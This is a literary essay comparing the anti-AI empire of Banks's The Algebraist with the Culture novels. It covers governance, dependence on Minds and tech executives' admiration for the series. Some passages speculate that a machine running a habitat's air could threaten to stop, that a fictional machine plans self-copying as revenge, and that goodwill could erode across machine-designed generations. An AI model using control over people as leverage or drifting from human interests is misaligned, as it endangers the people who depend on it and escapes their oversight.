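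A character in *The Algebraist* rants about the ownership of a space habitat. On one of the Culture's Orbitals, that character would have had a vote on it. The critic Paul Kincaid, in Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview about Iain Banks 2* (2024), says Banks was always careful to give the Culture no ranks, officers or hierarchy. The Mercatoria is built almost entirely on them. Even Taak's place as the next head of his family depends on the rules of his caste.

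The Culture has no money, and its people can have almost any object they like. In his essay, Banks argues that economic planning could be both more productive and more moral than a market, provided that ordinary citizens took a constant part in setting its goals. The Culture has moved beyond planning because it has so little left to ration, and work is a kind of play for its humans. In The Algebraist, Taak's family has servants in black uniforms, who would have no reason to take such jobs in the Culture. The Head Gardener might well keep gardening there, since it enjoys the work, but it could do so openly as an AI.

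The treatment of offenders differs just as much. The Culture offers a murderer treatment and assigns a "slap-drone" to follow the killer for life and prevent another murder. It counts destroying an artificial intelligence's personality as murder. People who want to rule others usually end up playing elaborate games in virtual reality. A Culture citizen with the ambitions of the warlord Luseferous could get a starship and set off to become emperor of some backward planet, but Contact, the organization that deals with other civilizations, would follow and stop any harm.

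Banks writes that a small number of the Culture's machines also turn out to have personality problems, and that the Culture lets each of them choose between cooperating in its own redesign, accepting a more limited role and going into supervised exile. The Culture therefore judges these machines individually, which the needle ships' crews never attempt.

Whole groups can also leave the Culture, whereas the Mercatoria attacks people who live outside it. When the Culture voted to fight the Idirans, a religious and expansionist civilization, the minority of ships and habitats that disagreed declared themselves neutral. Many never came back, and this Peace faction still includes millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals.

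The Culture is much less gentle with its neighbours. Special Circumstances, the branch of Contact that handles espionage and sabotage, manipulates other societies for what it believes is their own good. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009), Alan Jacobs describes how Contact secretly encouraged a reform movement among the Chelgrians, a species with a strict caste system, and caused a civil war in which billions died. A Chelgrian would have had good reason to fear the Minds, even though they meant well.

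### A habitat that depends on a machine

If inspectors in the Culture found a thinking machine controlling the air, water and heating of a habitat of ten thousand people, they would have nothing to report, because almost every Orbital has such a machine. The residents would probably know it well and might argue with it about the amount of parkland, and destroying it would be murder.

In the Mercatoria, the machine's existence is a capital offence. If the inspectors kill it immediately, the air may fail and the residents may die. They could first evacuate everyone, or bring in engineers and simpler computers to take over, but either would take time, during which the machine would know it was going to be killed and would still control the air.

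The residents have a strong reason to keep the inspectors out. Banks argues in his essay that people who live in space always know how much they rely on each other and on their technology, and that this makes them stick together. Here the technology they rely on is also a fugitive. Some may like the machine and others may fear it, but they all need it, so the ban gives ten thousand otherwise obedient people a motive to break the law.

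The example also supports the Mercatoria's case a little, because a machine that can keep ten thousand people alive can also threaten to stop. The Culture runs this risk on a far larger scale, since an Orbital's Hub could kill billions of people, but nobody there seems to worry about it. A government could reasonably require a backup air system that people could run by hand. That would address the danger without killing anyone, and it would make sense in the Culture too.

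### How the Mercatoria keeps control

Banks did not expect a state like the Mercatoria to last. In Salon's *The future perfect* (2005), he said a state keeps control largely because it can come and get people, as when federal agents besieged a religious sect on a ranch near Waco, Texas, in 1993. He argued that once people can live almost anywhere in space, this becomes impossible and the idea of the state starts to wither away. He thought it hardly mattered whether the state began as fascist, communist or free-market.

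In the essay, Banks reasons that ships and habitats have to be nearly self-sufficient to survive, and that many of them can move. A state can still destroy a rebel habitat, but it then loses whatever the habitat produced. Banks also writes that in all but the most repressive societies, a state that kills a hundred rebels will end up facing two or three hundred.

Yet the Mercatoria has governed most of the galaxy for thousands of years. Banks doesn't explain this in the essay or the interviews, but the novel suggests two reasons. The first is the wormholes. A Culture ship travels faster than light under its own power, and the largest ships have all of the Culture's knowledge and abilities, so a group that leaves on one gives up very little. A group that leaves the Mercatoria loses the use of its portals and may be centuries from anybody else. In the novel, Banks compares a system without a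 portal to a "dull and muddy valley" where a person might be stuck for life, and a system with one to part of a great, glittering city. The threat of losing their portals could keep many systems obedient without a battle.

The ban may be the second reason. In the Culture's history, artificial intelligence arrived at about the same time as life in space, and the machines helped the breakaway habitats survive. A rebel habitat in *The Algebraist* has to manage without that help or commit a further crime. Without machines, it needs enough trained people to run and repair every system, and it must bring in any it cannot train itself. The Mercatoria's ban therefore makes independence harder even for people who have no interest in thinking machines.

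Both explanations are inferences, and the Ulubis system fits the first poorly because the Mercatoria still rules there even though the portal is gone. The promise of a new portal may help keep the system loyal, but local officials with their own soldiers are probably just as important. The Beyonders fit neither explanation well, since they have neither won nor disappeared, and they can destroy the portals that the empire's control depends on.

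The empire's survival doesn't refute Banks's theory, either. In the essay, he assumes that repressive states have sometimes beaten their rebels, but says they have to win every time because the rebels need only one victory. Taak fits the theory well, because the Mercatoria's cruelty turned him from a respectable scholar into an enemy agent.

### Did Banks change his mind about machines?

In an October 2004 interview with Johnstone about the novel, Banks called the Mercatoria "the opposite of the Culture" and compared it to our own society in its power politics and "capitalist ethos". He considered the Mercatoria just as useful as the Culture for examining society, only from a different perspective. He did not mention machines, so the interview doesn't show whether he thought of the ban as central or as just another of the empire's unpleasant features.

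The book's date might suggest that Banks had changed his mind about intelligent machines. Kincaid believes Banks meant *Look to Windward* (2000) to be the last Culture novel, though he admits he could be wrong about Banks's plans for the series. The next one came out eight years later, and *The Algebraist* appeared midway between the two. Kincaid also thinks Banks came to question whether the Culture was really a utopia. A writer with such doubts could have used a new setting to imagine machines that deserved to be feared.

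The way he writes the machines suggests that he didn't. According to the essay, the Culture's artificial intelligences are designed to want to live, experience and understand things, and to enjoy their own thoughts. This fits both the machine in the ice, with its interrupted studies, and the gardener, with its lawn. Either could be a Culture machine, probably closer to a drone than to a Mind, except that it lives under a government that persecutes artificial intelligences.

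The clearest difference is fear. Banks describes the galaxy of the Culture novels as a playground for machines that "know everything except fear" and what is in the next unexplored star system. In The Algebraist, the machine in the ice knows fear well, and any new system it enters might contain hunters.

The two also differ over why machines might copy themselves. In the essay, Banks argues that an artificial intelligence would think it mad and, worse, boring to fill the galaxy with copies of itself, because there would be nothing left to discover. In The Algebraist, the machine in the ice thinks of multiplying as a way to take revenge. Fear of boredom is less likely to stop a machine that is fighting for its life than one that is content. Even in the Culture's galaxy, outbreaks of self-copying machines sometimes happen, probably by accident.

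Banks told Salon that he likes writing sarcastic characters who aren't human, and that the Dwellers get the lines he would have given to drones in a Culture novel. This also makes sense within the story. A drone can be rude because it has the same rights as the person it insults, and a Dweller can because nobody dares attack it. The gardener has neither protection, so it has to be polite.

The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns suggests that advanced anarchist societies fascinated Banks, who wrote both the Culture and the Dwellers as such societies. In *The Algebraist*, Banks seems to have kept his sympathy for machines and his liking for anarchy, but expressed the first through the gardener and the second through the Dwellers, and surrounded both with an empire of the kind he hated. None of the machines in the book governs anyone, so it leaves open whether machines far cleverer than people would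 rule them kindly, and a reader could want the gardener to live in peace without wanting people to be governed by a Mind.

### Are the Culture's people only pets?

Banks said frankly that the Minds have little need for anyone else. In the essay he writes that humans and drones aboard a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He softened this slightly for Conyers, adding that humans give the Minds a reason to live and something to do.

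Kincaid says that Minds and humans are equal members of the Culture and that greater ability does not make one superior to the other, so he thinks it would be a mistake to see the humans as pets. Jacobs thinks the Minds hold all the power, since they watch over every inhabitant and even invented the language that shapes how the Culture's people think. Both can be right, since Kincaid is describing how Minds regard people while Jacobs is describing what Minds can do to them, and humans can be equal members of the Culture without having any power over the Minds.

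Voting doesn't remove this imbalance, because the machines usually carry out the results. If a Hub refused to carry out a vote, its residents could complain to other Minds, but they could hardly force it to obey. Banks jokes in the essay that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to their guests. People in the Mercatoria also depend on their rulers, who don't always pretend to listen to them.

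Kincaid has also argued that comfort is not enough for a full life. Nick Hubble, who reviewed Kincaid's book *Iain M. Banks* (2017) for Strange Horizons, disagrees with much of what it says about the Culture. They differ, for example, over *The State of the Art*, a short Culture novel in which a man named Linter gives up his citizenship to live on Earth in the 1970s. Kincaid reads the story as a warning not to want the Culture's dream. Hubble points out that the narrator is another character, who thinks Linter is being selfish, and that Banks leaves readers free to side with either. Hubble's reading is a good answer to the claim that Banks was secretly against his own utopia. But even a very happy person can be at someone else's mercy, so it doesn't answer the complaint about dependence.

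The hardest question is why the Minds are kind. Banks says in the essay that real artificial intelligences might refuse to have anything to do with us. If they did cooperate, he thinks it "quite possible" that they would agree to help, and he suggests that their software could be designed to make this more likely. But other machines have designed the Culture's artificial intelligences for nearly all of its history, so a small flaw could grow from one generation to the next. If each generation passed on ninety-nine per cent of its goodwill, only about a third would be left after a hundred generations. The Minds might notice the loss, but they would correct it only if they still wanted to.

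Banks knew he had left this gap. When Salon asked how we could get from here to the Culture, he said he had "cunningly managed to sidestep that part". In his darker moments, he suspected that humans were too nasty for it and would have to change their genes first. He later told Conyers that the Culture was "more of a symbol, not a blueprint". A novelist can begin with kind machines and see what follows, but somebody who plans to build a Mind would need the explanation Banks left out.

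### The Culture's admirers in the technology industry

Several people trying to build powerful artificial intelligence have praised the Culture, and Boucher and McAvan (2026) collect their remarks in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*. Elon Musk called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" and named his family office Excession, after a Culture novel. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning one in which machines have matched general human intelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy".

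Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games*, the second Culture novel, for his public reading list in 2015, and Jeff Bezos called Banks a huge personal favourite when Amazon was trying to make a Culture television series. These are weaker evidence, since people can love a novel without wanting to live in its world. Sam Altman is a different case, because the connection between OpenAI's plans under him and the Culture comes from commentators.

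Boucher and McAvan think this enthusiasm is politically useful. An executive who promises a future of abundance under kind machines can present lost jobs and concentrated power as necessary for reaching it. They compare this to Special Circumstances, which does bad things for good ends, and argue that admirers of the series miss Banks's irony about it. They don't claim that the novels determine what the companies do. The public remarks they quote show what these men like to say about the future. Showing that the Culture had affected a decision would take other evidence, such as internal documents.

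Banks would probably have disliked some of the people who invoke the Culture. He told Conyers that libertarianism was "about as right-wing as you can get", and he meant the Culture as an alternative to selfishness. But he never explained how the Culture came about, so anyone can claim to be working towards it.

An essay in UnHerd draws a more cautious lesson from the same books. It argues that the Culture's humans have rich lives but are "bit-players", and that any superintelligent machines we build will be sovereign too, so we need to ensure they are on our side. This is sensible, but it turns Banks's starting assumption, that the machines are on our side, into the main problem engineers have to solve.

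*The Algebraist* is less prominent in this discussion. Boucher and McAvan list six Culture novels in their references but not *The Algebraist*, and the remarks they quote from executives are all about the Culture or Banks.
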